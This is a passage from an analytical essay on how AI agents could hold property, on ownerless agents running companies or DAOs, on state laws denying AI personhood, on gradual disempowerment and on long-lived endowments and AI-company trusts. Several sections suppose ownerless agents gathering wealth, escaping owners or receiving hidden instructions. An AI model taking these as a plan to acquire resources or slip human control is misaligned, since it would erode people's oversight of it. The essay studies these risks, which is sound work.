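An AI proxy that reads company papers and votes on a small shareholder's behalf would reduce the cost of taking part. If AI cut the cost of the whole campaign to $1,000, the break-even share would fall to 0.01 per cent. Each of the million equal shareholders would still have only a hundredth of that, but their proxies could pool money. Even at the original cost, each shareholder would contribute only 10 cents to gain $10. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make such deals much cheaper to negotiate and enforce.

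Even when proxies can negotiate easily, shareholders are still tempted to let others pay, since one who contributes nothing still gets the $10. The proxies could agree to collect 20 cents each once half of the shareholders had joined, but one person's refusal would almost never decide whether they reached half, so each shareholder would still have a reason to refuse. Still, the sums are so small that many people might just leave their proxy on a cooperative setting. If most shareholders used one supplier's proxy and never changed the default, the supplier that chose it would in effect control their votes.

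The inequality also leaves out non-financial motives. Someone who cares about the reform for other reasons may pay for it even with a tiny holding, or none. That is encouraging for people with long-term aims, but it also applies to people with worse aims.

### Agents without a human owner

An agent can also end up with no owner. Fagan's example is a newsletter run by software that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes their payments and pays for its own server. If everyone lost track of who owned the software, the newsletter would keep arriving.

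Xu describes how such an agent could buy computing power. Suppliers would list their machines on a blockchain, and the agent would bid for time on them with money it had earned and kept in its own digital wallet. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key can spend the money, so an agent with the key possesses it. This is weaker than legal ownership, because the agent couldn't go to court if somebody stole the money.

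A company might give the agent a stronger position. The usual proposal relies on the American limited liability company, whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. A founder sets up the company, signs an agreement binding it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still hold property and make contracts while it exists. Many states require a company without members to close after about 90 days, so a variant has two companies own each other. It is far from clear that courts would accept either arrangement.

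A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), by contrast, starts with many members, who vote with digital tokens. A smart contract then carries out the result. Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming let a DAO register as a company. The members are normally people, but if they can freely transfer their tokens, agents could eventually hold all the tokens.

The most direct route would be to make the agent itself a legal person. A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, which already includes companies. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out, an AI system with this status could sign contracts, own property and appear in court.

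Businesses are already moving towards the company route. In May 2026, Arvanaghi announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that customers of the financial firm Meow could have an AI agent form a company and open its bank account in one conversation. This is the vendor's own claim, and the agent guides a human customer through the steps, so the company still has an owner. In Delaware, supporters of a proposed legal form called an Artificial Intelligence Company want agents to oversee whole businesses. Jenkins (2026) expected legislators to receive a bill in 2027. These companies would also have owners, and the proposal is partly meant to shield those owners from liability for what the agents do.

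### Laws that deny AI personhood

Current law generally treats AI systems as tools or products that cannot own assets, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes. Several American states have tried to prevent this from changing by denying AI legal personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, covering AI along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, land, plants and the weather. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms and every type of machine from the definition of "person" in its code, according to FastDemocracy.

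Counts of these laws vary. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota, but Liebman explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Ohio is considering one that would also bar AI systems from owning property, according to BeInCrypto. The EU has abandoned both a proposed "electronic personhood" and an AI liability directive, according to other work cited in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

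The Regulatory Review objects that the American laws and bills close the question permanently, because none expires or requires a scientific review. This seems overstated, since a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it has the votes. A court might also strike one down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers. But somebody has to campaign for repeal, and agents without standing or votes could not do that themselves.

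These laws may also leave open an easier route, in which an AI agent runs a company that owns property, such as a warehouse, that the agent cannot own itself. Utah and Tennessee refuse to treat an AI system as a person, but both let a company govern itself by smart contract. Companies remain legal persons in Idaho as well, and Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that the state's ban conflicts with this when AI operates the company.

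### Should agents own property?

One argument for AI property rights is that victims need somebody to sue. Courts have long allowed claims against a ship itself, because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes allowing such claims against an agent that earns its own server costs and has no identifiable owner. Fortune (2026) published a similar case for the Delaware plan, on the grounds that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct visible and give people seeking damages something to sue. The comparison with ships is weak because a court can hold a valuable ship in harbour, while an agent might have copies elsewhere and very little money.

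Property might also give agents a reason to behave. Goldstein and Salib think an agent that only carries out its owner's wishes needs no rights, because the threat of penalties for the owner will affect what it does. They would give an agent with its own goals both rights and duties, so that it had something to lose. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* mentions a small pilot in which the developers of Claude, an AI system, donated to a charity that it "chose". The paper suggests that rewards for good behaviour might be more dependable if Claude could hold assets itself.

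The opposing argument that has moved legislators is that people could escape responsibility by blaming the AI. Evans reports in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that the Ohio bill is meant to prevent this. Jenkins makes a similar complaint about the Delaware proposal, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous system. A law could meet this objection by keeping the human owner liable alongside the agent, but that doesn't help when the agent has no owner.

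*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises a larger worry, that agents might together hold enough wealth to sway markets and politics or keep resources from human use. The growth formula from the previous section shows how this could happen without theft or conspiracy. Suppose agents start with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest everything, while humans spend two-fifths of the return on their property. At a continuously compounded return of 5 per cent a year, the agents would own half of all wealth after about 230 years. If reinvested wealth doubled every month, as in Hanson's fastest scenario, they would reach half in about 17 months. Agents might spend some of their returns too, but they wouldn't need to pay for food or retirement.

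Tax is also a problem. Fagan takes up the economist Tyler Cowen's question of why anyone would own an AI system and pay tax on it if they could renounce ownership and still enjoy its services. Suppose a tax-filing service charges $100, has costs of $80 and pays a quarter of its profit in tax, which leaves $15. An ownerless service with the same costs and no tax could charge $95 and still keep $15, so customers would gradually move to it.

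Cowen thinks nobody would own agents that other agents created without instructions. Fagan would use old rules of property law to assign them owners. An agent that can be traced to its creator would belong to that creator, much as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. An untraceable agent would belong to the person or firm with exclusive use of the server it runs on. If it runs in a large shared data centre, it would go to the first party to decrypt it and take custody. If that would cost more than the agent is worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

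The rule of first possession would give people a reason to bring stray agents back under control, but it would also tempt thieves, who could hijack a company's agent, erase the records and claim to have found it ownerless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes a register limited to agents with a clear owner. A registered agent would have a credential that expires, and if it lost touch with its owner, every system that checks credentials would turn it away. This depends on enough of the economy checking credentials, since an ownerless agent could still trade with anybody who didn't.

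### States that live on taxes from AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their governments even if no AI system seizes power. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. An educated workforce made a country richer, and a motivated army was easier to raise from people with some political rights, so rulers had practical reasons to provide schools and widen the vote. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, those reasons become much weaker.

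Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't tax its people gives them less reason to take part in politics, and it can use its other income to keep the elite and the military loyal. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Redistribution might make the problem worse, because citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

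*Position* (2026) uses this argument to support a tax on AI use, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their reason to care. But it also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. The Gulf states better illustrate a different danger. Their governments often provide generously for citizens but give them little political power.

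Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison misreads the theory of rentier states. In Hazem Beblawi's version, the income must come from abroad, and only a small part of the population helps collect it. A Gulf state owns the oil, sells it to foreigners and needs few citizens to help. A state that taxes privately owned AI would instead depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. If redistribution let ordinary people buy AI systems, the state would depend on a large part of the population again. Companies would also still produce what ordinary people wanted, because those people would have money to spend.

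This reply works best when many citizens own AI. If three companies own nearly all of it, their boards hold the power to withhold taxes, and ordinary citizens can't threaten anyone by striking. Goldstein and Salib have a separate answer for this case that relies on elections. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If the leader needs only 1,000 supporters, each can get $1 million. If the leader needs 10 million voters, each can get only $100, and hospitals or roads that serve everyone may win more votes than cash payments. A majority could therefore make the leader tax, regulate or expropriate even a single dominant AI company. Norway's government, for example, still answers to voters despite the country's great oil wealth.

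But this assumes that elections will still constrain governments, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. They think voting might continue even when strikes, protests and disobedient soldiers can no longer help enforce the results. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and people still staff its army and civil service. Goldstein and Salib suggest that new weapons could make citizens more dangerous to a state, and that AI agents might have their own disputes with its leaders. Either might restrain a government without necessarily making it serve human voters.

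Each side's argument fits only some patterns of ownership. A government that owned the dominant AI system and sold its services abroad would fit Beblawi's theory almost perfectly, and so might a small country living on taxes from a few data centres that serve foreign customers. If AI systems had millions of domestic owners, the rentier comparison would largely fail, though the worry about automated soldiers would remain. The hardest case to judge is an established democracy where a few private owners hold the AI systems. The outcome there probably depends on whether voters use their power to spread ownership while the state still needs them for other things.

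Both arguments would matter less if people kept earning wages. Goldstein and Salib think this is possible even if AI is better at everything, because AI systems may have more valuable work to do than some jobs people could take. But they accept that wages could collapse if AI competed for scarce resources that people need to live.

### Dispersed ownership as protection against capture

Small owners find it hard to organise a useful reform, but the same difficulty can hinder a harmful one. Suppose a new rule would transfer $10 million from the public to the owners of AI agents, and lobbying for it would cost $100,000. A single owner would pay for the lobbying. If a thousand owners shared the gain equally, each would receive $10,000, and none would lobby alone. Ten million members of the public who each lost a dollar wouldn't campaign against the rule either, so the public is most at risk when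 its losses are spread across many people and a few owners receive the gains.

Dispersed ownership also makes secret control difficult. Suppose somebody wants to plant hidden instructions in most of the world's agents, and each owner they approach has a 1 per cent chance of exposing them. The chance of exposure is about 3 per cent if they have to approach three owners, and more than 99.99 per cent if they have to approach a thousand.

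Both benefits come from separate control, so having many shareholders isn't enough. A company with a million shareholders lobbies through its managers, who avoid the small owner's problem because they spend the company's money. A trade association can do much the same for a thousand small firms. And if a million people own agents that all receive updates from one supplier, anyone who wants to control the agents only has to approach that supplier. Judging how well protected an economy is would require counting the separate parties who can change what its agents do, and there could be far fewer of them than owners.

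The order of events therefore matters to anyone trying to shape the long run. While a few companies control most agents, a reformer needs to convince only a few boards, and so does anyone with worse intentions. Once control has spread, both good and bad changes become harder, and the rules already in force are more likely to stay.

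## Leaving wealth to organisations meant to last

Someone who cannot change the rules of an AI economy today might leave money to an organisation that could try later, which Hanson describes as one straightforward approach. Influence depends mainly on share of the world's wealth, so the organisation gains influence only if its fund grows faster than everyone else's wealth.

Write r for the yearly return on the fund's investments after inflation, d for the fraction the trustees pay out each year, g for the growth of the world's wealth, and h for the yearly risk that somebody takes the fund, wastes it or diverts it from its purpose. After T years, the fund's expected share is its original share multiplied by

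exp((r − d − g − h)T).

Suppose r is 5 per cent, g is 3 per cent, h is 1 per cent, and the trustees pay out nothing for 100 years. The chance that the fund survives is exp(−1), or 37 per cent. If it survives, its share of the world's wealth will be exp(2), or 7.4, times what it was. The expected share is the product of the two, 2.7 times the original, so the gamble is favourable on average even though the fund will probably not survive.

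A payout of 2 per cent a year reverses this result. A surviving fund's share then stays constant, but the expected share falls to 37 per cent of the original. The grants may do a lot of good, but the trustees can't spend like an ordinary charity and also have the fund grow faster than the rest of the world. The MacArthur Foundation notes that many perpetual American foundations aim to keep the inflation-adjusted value of their assets from falling. If such a foundation only maintained that value in a world growing at 3 per cent a year, it would have about 5 per cent of its original share after a century.

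### The googol argument

Hanson once made a much stronger claim for long-term investment, quoted in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*. He argued that an investment returning 2 per cent a year for 12,000 years grows by a factor of more than a googol (10¹⁰⁰), even after allowing for only a 1-in-1,000 chance that people will exist then and receive the money. He asks how anyone who isn't eager to invest this way can claim to care about those people. The arithmetic is correct, since 1.02¹²⁰⁰⁰ is about 10¹⁰³, and dividing by 1,000 leaves about 10¹⁰⁰.

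But the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For one dollar to grow this much in real terms, each atom would have to be worth about a billion times the world's current annual output. Karnofsky similarly argues in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that today's rate of economic growth cannot continue for another 10,000 years.

A fund's share of the world's wealth would reach its limit much sooner. If the fund started with one millionth of the total and grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the world's wealth, it would own everything after about 690 years. Its advantage would have to disappear before then, because a fund that makes up most of the economy can't grow much faster than the economy does.

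The 1-in-1,000 chance is also strange because it stays the same however long the money has to last. A commenter on the essay replaces it with a constant yearly risk of total loss. At 0.01 per cent a year, the money has about a 30 per cent chance of lasting 12,000 years, and at 1 per cent, about 4 in 10⁵³. Multiplying even the second chance by 10¹⁰³ leaves an expected gain of more than 10⁵⁰. Physical limits aside, Hanson's argument fails only if the yearly risk is greater than the yearly return.

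In another comment, the essayist Gwern Branwen cites an estimate that 99 per cent of businesses and organisations disappear within a century. That is equivalent to a risk of about 4.6 per cent a year, well above Hanson's 2 per cent return.

### How long organisations have lasted

Gwern's figure covers organisations in general, and most of their founders probably never planned for them to last centuries. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues measured the lifespans of more than 25,000 American companies. They found that about half of listed companies disappeared from the market within roughly ten years, regardless of their age. Many merged with another company instead of failing, though a merger can also end a founder's plans.

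Institutions designed to last seem to do better. The economist Philip Trammell told the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that a cursory look at such institutions over about a thousand years suggested an annual risk of half a per cent, including seizure and drift from their original values. He called the figure very tentative.

Financial history gives a lower figure for national expropriation alone. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton's records cover 23 countries from 1900. Revolutions wiped out investors completely in two of them, Russia and China, which is about one such loss per 1,360 country-years.

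The table uses the earlier values for return and growth, with no payout. An endowment's expected value grows faster than the world economy only when the yearly risk is below 2 per cent.

| Basis for the risk | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected share, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed American companies | 6.6% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Organisations in general (Gwern) | 4.6% | 1% | 0.07 |
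| Institutions meant to last (Trammell) | 0.5% | 61% | 4.5 |
| National expropriation only | 0.07% | 93% | 6.9 |

The expropriation figure leaves out cases where a government takes one rich organisation's property and leaves everyone else's alone. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries in the 1530s, although property there was otherwise unusually secure. Gwern says the Church had owned about a quarter of the country, and argues that large fortunes attract people who try to take them. Trammell disputes that the risk has to rise with size. If it does, an endowment can expect to grow only up to a limit. Suppose the yearly risk were 1 per cent for a small fund and 2 per cent for a very large one. The large fund's expected share could then stop rising, even if its investments still did better than the economy.

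Courts and legislatures can also stop a fund from accumulating income without seizing the fund itself. Peter Thellusson, a London banker who died in 1797, ordered his trustees to accumulate the income from his estate until every son and grandson alive at his death had died. Parliament responded in 1800 by limiting such accumulation, usually to 21 years, and English law still generally applies that limit to charitable trusts. In the twentieth century the American lawyer Jonathan Holdeen set up trusts to grow for 500 to 1,000 years and eventually pay for Pennsylvania's government. Pennsylvania's courts refused to let the income accumulate for that long.

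Poor investment can deplete an estate as seizure does, but more slowly. Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber magnate, left an estate that his heirs could not divide until almost a century after his death. Gwern estimates that it lost about 75 per cent of its real value in that time, even though it made only minor payments and none of it was expropriated. Its real return was about minus 1.5 per cent a year, during a period when the American economy grew enormously.

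Benjamin Franklin's bequests did much better. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, for loans to young tradesmen. After a century the cities were to spend most of the money on public works, and after two centuries the rest would become available. By 1990 Boston's fund was worth about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2.3 million, real returns of 2.2 and 1.8 per cent a year. But each would have needed roughly $140 million to keep pace with the American economy, so relative to the economy the funds had shrunk to 2 to 4 per cent of their original size. The spending that Franklin ordered after the first century explains some of the gap. Apprenticeships also became rare, so fewer people qualified for the loans.

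An organisation can also keep its money but abandon its founder's aims. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul for ever. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, wrote in *The God Delusion* (2006) that the college now had one chaplain and said two prayers a year for Wykeham. The college has flourished, but most of its endowment no longer serves Wykeham's main purpose. We cannot infer much from the college's age about how long a closed fund would last, because universities also receive fees and new gifts.

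Strict instructions might prevent this drift, but they can also make a fund useless when circumstances change. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) that founders of waqfs, the perpetual endowments of Islamic law, fixed the endowments' purposes and management so rigidly that later managers struggled to adapt. A looser charter gives managers more freedom, but it also makes the fund easier to capture. Hanson lists taking control of an existing church or government among the ways to influence the future, and anyone who succeeds at this presumably thwarts an earlier founder's plans.

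Gwern infers from the disappearance of so many waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) that perpetual endowments almost never work. Trammell replies that the failures were not independent. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a conquest that closes every endowment in a region, the chance that any of them will still exist after 1,000 years is only 0.7 per cent, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Gwern answers that thousands of separately managed endowments still failed, and that most were certainly meant to be permanent.

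Trammell's argument seems right as a point about statistics, since a thousand closures after one conquest are closer to one observation than to a thousand. It doesn't make the record encouraging, but it suggests spreading wealth across funds in different places, because funds under one government might all disappear together. If ten funds each have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and their risks are truly independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one survives.

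Uncertainty about the risk also raises the expected result. If h is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, it averages 1 per cent, as in the first example, but the expected share after a century is 4.2 times the original instead of 2.7. This is because nearly all the gain comes from the case without risk. A founder persuaded by this is betting mainly on the risk being unusually low.

### The case for waiting

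Trammell has developed the main economic argument for philanthropists to wait before giving. Most people would rather have benefits sooner, so borrowers must pay them interest to save. A philanthropist who cares equally about all generations earns the same interest without needing to be compensated for waiting.

The presence of less patient donors strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose a patient and an impatient donor both support scholarships, and the impatient one plans to spend everything within ten years. If the patient donor gives now, the impatient donor may give less, so the number of scholarships rises by less than the gift would pay for. The patient donor can instead wait until the other's money runs out. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that patient funders often invest everything for long periods. The abstract of *Discounting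 for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) makes an exception for patient funders rich enough to use subsidies to get the others to follow the patient funders' preferred schedule.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people now, and they invested it at 7 per cent a year, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century, the same as a foundation earning that return. If they would prefer to spend the money sooner, it is hard to see why the donor should overrule them. Trammell answers that people give too little weight to their later lives and their descendants, so a donor may do better for the whole family line by being more patient than its present members.

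This disagreement is about how best to help people, which isn't quite the same as how to influence institutions. Thousands of recipients could each invest wisely and still have no common plan for the rules of an AI economy. A founder who wants such a plan needs to keep the money together, and so has to worry about drift.

*Long term investment fund at Founders Pledge* tries to balance these concerns by proposing a fixed legal objective in purely moral terms, with "maximum benefit to all sentient beings" as a starting idea. The objective would not include a commitment to keep investing, so the managers could change strategy if, for example, the risk of expropriation rose sharply. That flexibility might have helped Franklin's trustees when they ran out of apprentices. But the objective protects only weakly against drift, because two honest managers could reach opposite conclusions about what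 benefits all sentient beings.

### Returns when capital does the work

An owner who spends less than the average would gain on other owners even if assets grew only as fast as the economy. The claim in section one that an investor's share would stay flat in that case is true of the average owner.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, consider an economy in which machines can do all the work. Today capital needs workers to use it, and a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise. Robots that need no workers would remain useful as they multiplied. The share of income going to the owners of capital, historically 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries, would then approach 100 per cent.

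In the simplest version of such an economy, the owners reinvest a fraction s of their returns, so total capital grows at

g = s × r.

A fund that spends nothing grows at r, so its advantage over the economy is (1 − s) × r. If the return is 5 per cent and owners on average reinvest three-fifths of it, the economy grows at 3 per cent and the fund's advantage is 2 percentage points, as in the first example. At a return of 50 per cent, the economy would grow at 30 per cent and the advantage would be 20 percentage points. A surviving fund could then increase its share 7.4-fold in ten years instead of a hundred. The risks might also speed up if political upheavals came as quickly as economic ones.

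Trammell and Patel point out that high returns would also weaken rules against accumulation. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. This minimum uses up the whole return when assets earn 5 per cent a year, but only a tenth of it when they earn 50 per cent. They expect slow-spending foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income unless governments raise the minimum.

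Trammell and Patel also expect the world to end up belonging mostly to those who start richest, save most and invest roughly according to the Kelly rule. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it avoids bets large enough to ruin the investor. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, betting everything on each toss gives the highest expected wealth, but leaves only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money after ten tosses. Betting a fifth of one's wealth each time, as under the Kelly rule, gives the fastest long-run growth. Trammell and Patel advise people who start far behind to take more risk than this, since it is their only hope of catching up, but admit that such people will probably go bust.

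A modest endowment may also lack access to the best investments. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. In Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026), a broker says he would rather invest in SpaceX at a valuation of $50 billion than wait for the stock market to offer it at $1.75 trillion, 35 times as much. So a small fund could earn less than the average return on capital and fall behind even in an economy that favours owners.

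The strongest reason to doubt very large gains is that patient saving could become common. If patient funds owned half of all capital and reinvested everything, while everyone else still reinvested three-fifths, the average saving rate would be 80 per cent. With a 5 per cent return, the funds would grow 1 percentage point a year faster than the whole economy, down from 2 points when their share was negligible. The gap would approach zero as they came to own nearly all capital.

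Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* questions whether wages would disappear. Concertgoers may be paying partly for human performers, even if robots could play just as well. If people spend much of their growing wealth on such things, workers will keep a share of income. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the debate mixes many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and whether some investors earn higher returns. The question about returns matters more for an endowment, because its share of the world's wealth could grow while wages remained high, or shrink after wages had vanished if its investments were poor.

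Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions, some of them false or even absurd. All of these calculations assume that shares and title deeds will still give their owners control. Trammell and Patel also think governments might tax large fortunes heavily or require rich people to spend a minimum amount each year. Either policy could stop the process, and a fund that owned a noticeable share of the world's wealth would be an obvious target.

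### Trustees that do not die

AI trustees could reduce some of the risks in h. Finnveden and colleagues' proposals for storing a founder's instructions (section two) would help most with drift. An AI trustee might also invest more competently than Burt's trustees did, and it would have no children to enrich. But even a trustee that never dies would give little protection against a legislature that bans accumulation or a government that takes the fund.

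Suppose expropriation, legal limits, mismanagement and drift each add a quarter of a percentage point to an organisation's annual risk of failure, for a total of 1 per cent. If AI trustees eliminated mismanagement and drift, the organisation's chance of lasting a century would rise from 37 to 61 per cent, and its expected share from 2.7 to 4.5 times the original. This would be a real improvement, though perhaps a smaller one than people might expect from an immortal trustee.

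AI trustees might also create a new shared risk, because a single flaw or dishonest update could divert a thousand endowments if they all relied on the same model. As long as the law did not allow an AI system to hold property, a human or a company would also have to remain the legal owner, and that owner might stop following the system's instructions.

Trammell and Patel expect automation to increase demand for "commitment technology", meaning ways to bind heirs or trustees to a plan. An AI system may be easier to commit to a policy than a person is. But if such commitments became easy to make, many families and charities would use them, and the average saving rate would rise. In June 2026, Patel, Trammell and the economist Alex Imas discussed what would happen if some people or AI systems valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. Such savers would never want to spend their wealth, while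 a charitable fund must eventually spend some. If they came to dominate the economy, the rate of return (r) would nearly equal the growth rate (g), and every payout would reduce the charitable fund's share of wealth.

### Foundations and trusts attached to AI companies

Two AI companies already have bodies of this general kind. One is the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with legal power over OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that no American charity is larger.

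The foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of its year-end assets. A 5 per cent payout would have been more than $8 billion. That year is a poor guide to future giving, because the company's restructuring created the foundation's present stake only in October. Still, its initial payout is almost exactly the low rate that favours an endowment in the formula.

The OpenAI Foundation is much less cautious in its investments, since nearly everything it has depends on one company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of this wealth exists only on paper and is not available for grants. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace. If OpenAI failed, the foundation would lose both its money and the company it was supposed to govern. Trustees following the Kelly rule would probably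 want to sell some of the shares and buy other assets.

The OpenAI foundation might be able to sell its ordinary shares without losing control of the company. CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), an article about investor risks on a Chinese financial site, reports that special Class N shares let the foundation choose almost the whole company board. The foundation would keep that power even after selling its ordinary shares. Its influence would then depend less on the endowment formula, because a later fall in its share of the company's wealth would not reduce its votes.

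Legal control may achieve little if the overseers are also the people being overseen. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that when the company restructured, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, would also sit on the company's board. Within a year, a second director was due to sit only on the foundation's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asked in the Chronicle whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

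OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board clearly had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without staff and money. A future board might depend less on employees if AI systems did most of the work. It would still need investors and computing power, and its control of the company would depend largely on who could give the AI systems orders.

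Anthropic separates power from wealth more clearly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors through Class T stock (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*). This power doesn't depend on the trust's wealth, so the trust doesn't need returns above the economy's growth rate to keep it.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its seven founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. They hold these votes through Founder LLC, whose single Class F share they direct by majority vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. UA.News reports that the founders would keep the same share of votes even if they sold their own shares. Ordinary investors therefore have little power to force a change that both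 the trust and the founders oppose. If the trust and the founders disagree, the trust can choose most of the board and the founders can decide other votes. It is not yet known how such a dispute would end.

The trust's influence also depends on Anthropic remaining important. If the trust's directors insisted on a safety practice that slowed the company, and customers moved to rivals, the trust would keep all its votes, but they would affect less and less of the AI economy. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance. An ordinary endowment can sell its shares in a failing company and invest elsewhere, but the trust can't move its voting power to another company.

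The founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. If they give it to long-lived foundations, those foundations will face the usual questions about how much to pay out, how far to diversify and how to avoid drifting from their original purpose.

### What the money can buy under competition

To affect institutions, even a successful endowment must eventually spend its money or use its votes. Until then it behaves much like any other owner that reinvests everything. In the first example, waiting a century makes sense only if the same influence will then require less than 2.7 times the share of the world's wealth that it requires now. For a rule that is easy to shape now and hard to change later, the required share could rise much more than that.

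A fund could use the money to pay owners to keep practices that competition would otherwise eliminate. Suppose having a person check large purchases reduces an owner's growth rate by 1 per cent of its value. In a world growing at 3 per cent a year, this costs the owner 0.03 per cent of their wealth annually. A fund with the original values of r, g and h could spend 1 per cent of its assets each year without reducing its expected share, so it could compensate owners who together had 33 times its wealth. If the practice reduced the growth rate by 20 per cent of its value, the cost would be 0.6 per cent a year, and the fund could compensate owners who together had only 1.7 times its wealth.

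These subsidies would need inspection, since owners could take the money and skip the checks. They would also have to continue for as long as the practice remained costly. If r fell to the level of g, the fund's expected share would shrink because of h, and each payment would speed up the loss. A fund might therefore achieve more by paying once for something that others will keep using at no extra cost, such as a better method of checking purchases.

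An organisation meant to last could also buy scarce things. A trust that owns a forest can keep it standing without persuading every timber company to change its practices. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now earn around 5 per cent of world income, but they expect that share to approach 100 per cent if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. A forest bought early might then become a much larger part of the world's wealth. But the trust would have to give up the income from cutting the trees, and the more valuable the land became, the more other people would want to take it.

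The trustees can instead keep the money invested and vote for different practices at the companies they own. If a reform costs those companies 0.03 percentage points of return a year, the fund's return falls from 5 to 4.97 per cent, which hardly changes its prospects. A reform that costs 2 points has the same effect on the fund as paying out 2 per cent of its assets every year. After a century, the fund's expected share would be 37 per cent of its starting share.

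## Building political institutions large enough to set common rules

When a fund votes for a costly reform at the companies it owns, rival companies don't have to adopt it. A government can impose the reform on every company in its territory, so none of them loses business to another, but foreign companies that avoid it still have an advantage. Hanson therefore thought people who dislike the probable structure of a robot economy might have to seek global regulation.

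Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, discusses two rules of this kind. Governments could require safety tests for any AI system that helps to develop other AI systems, or make companies pay AI systems for their work. MacAskill suggests both partly because they would slow AI development. But a country that adopted either rule alone would in effect penalise itself for acting responsibly, and in the selection model its share of the AI economy would shrink for as long as the rule remained costly.

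### Why few countries join a costly treaty

Countries could avoid this by adopting the rule together, but each would rather leave it to the others. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) made economic models of this problem well known. In the simplest version, N countries can each contribute to a common aim, such as slowing a race to build dangerous AI systems. Contributing costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. If c is greater than b but less than Nb, no country contributes by itself, even though they would all be better off if everyone did.

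Suppose k countries sign a treaty and then do whatever is best for them as a group. When they all contribute, each receives kb and pays c, so they will carry out the treaty only if

kb ≥ c.

The stable treaty has the smallest number of members that can gain by contributing together. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each member pays c = 3.5 to give every country a benefit of b = 1. The stable treaty then has four members, each of which receives 4 and pays 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop contributing, because each would be paying 3.5 to receive 3. The country that left would then get nothing, so all four stay. A fifth member would do better to leave, because the other four would carry on without it. It would receive 4 for free outside the treaty, compared with a net gain of 1.5 inside.

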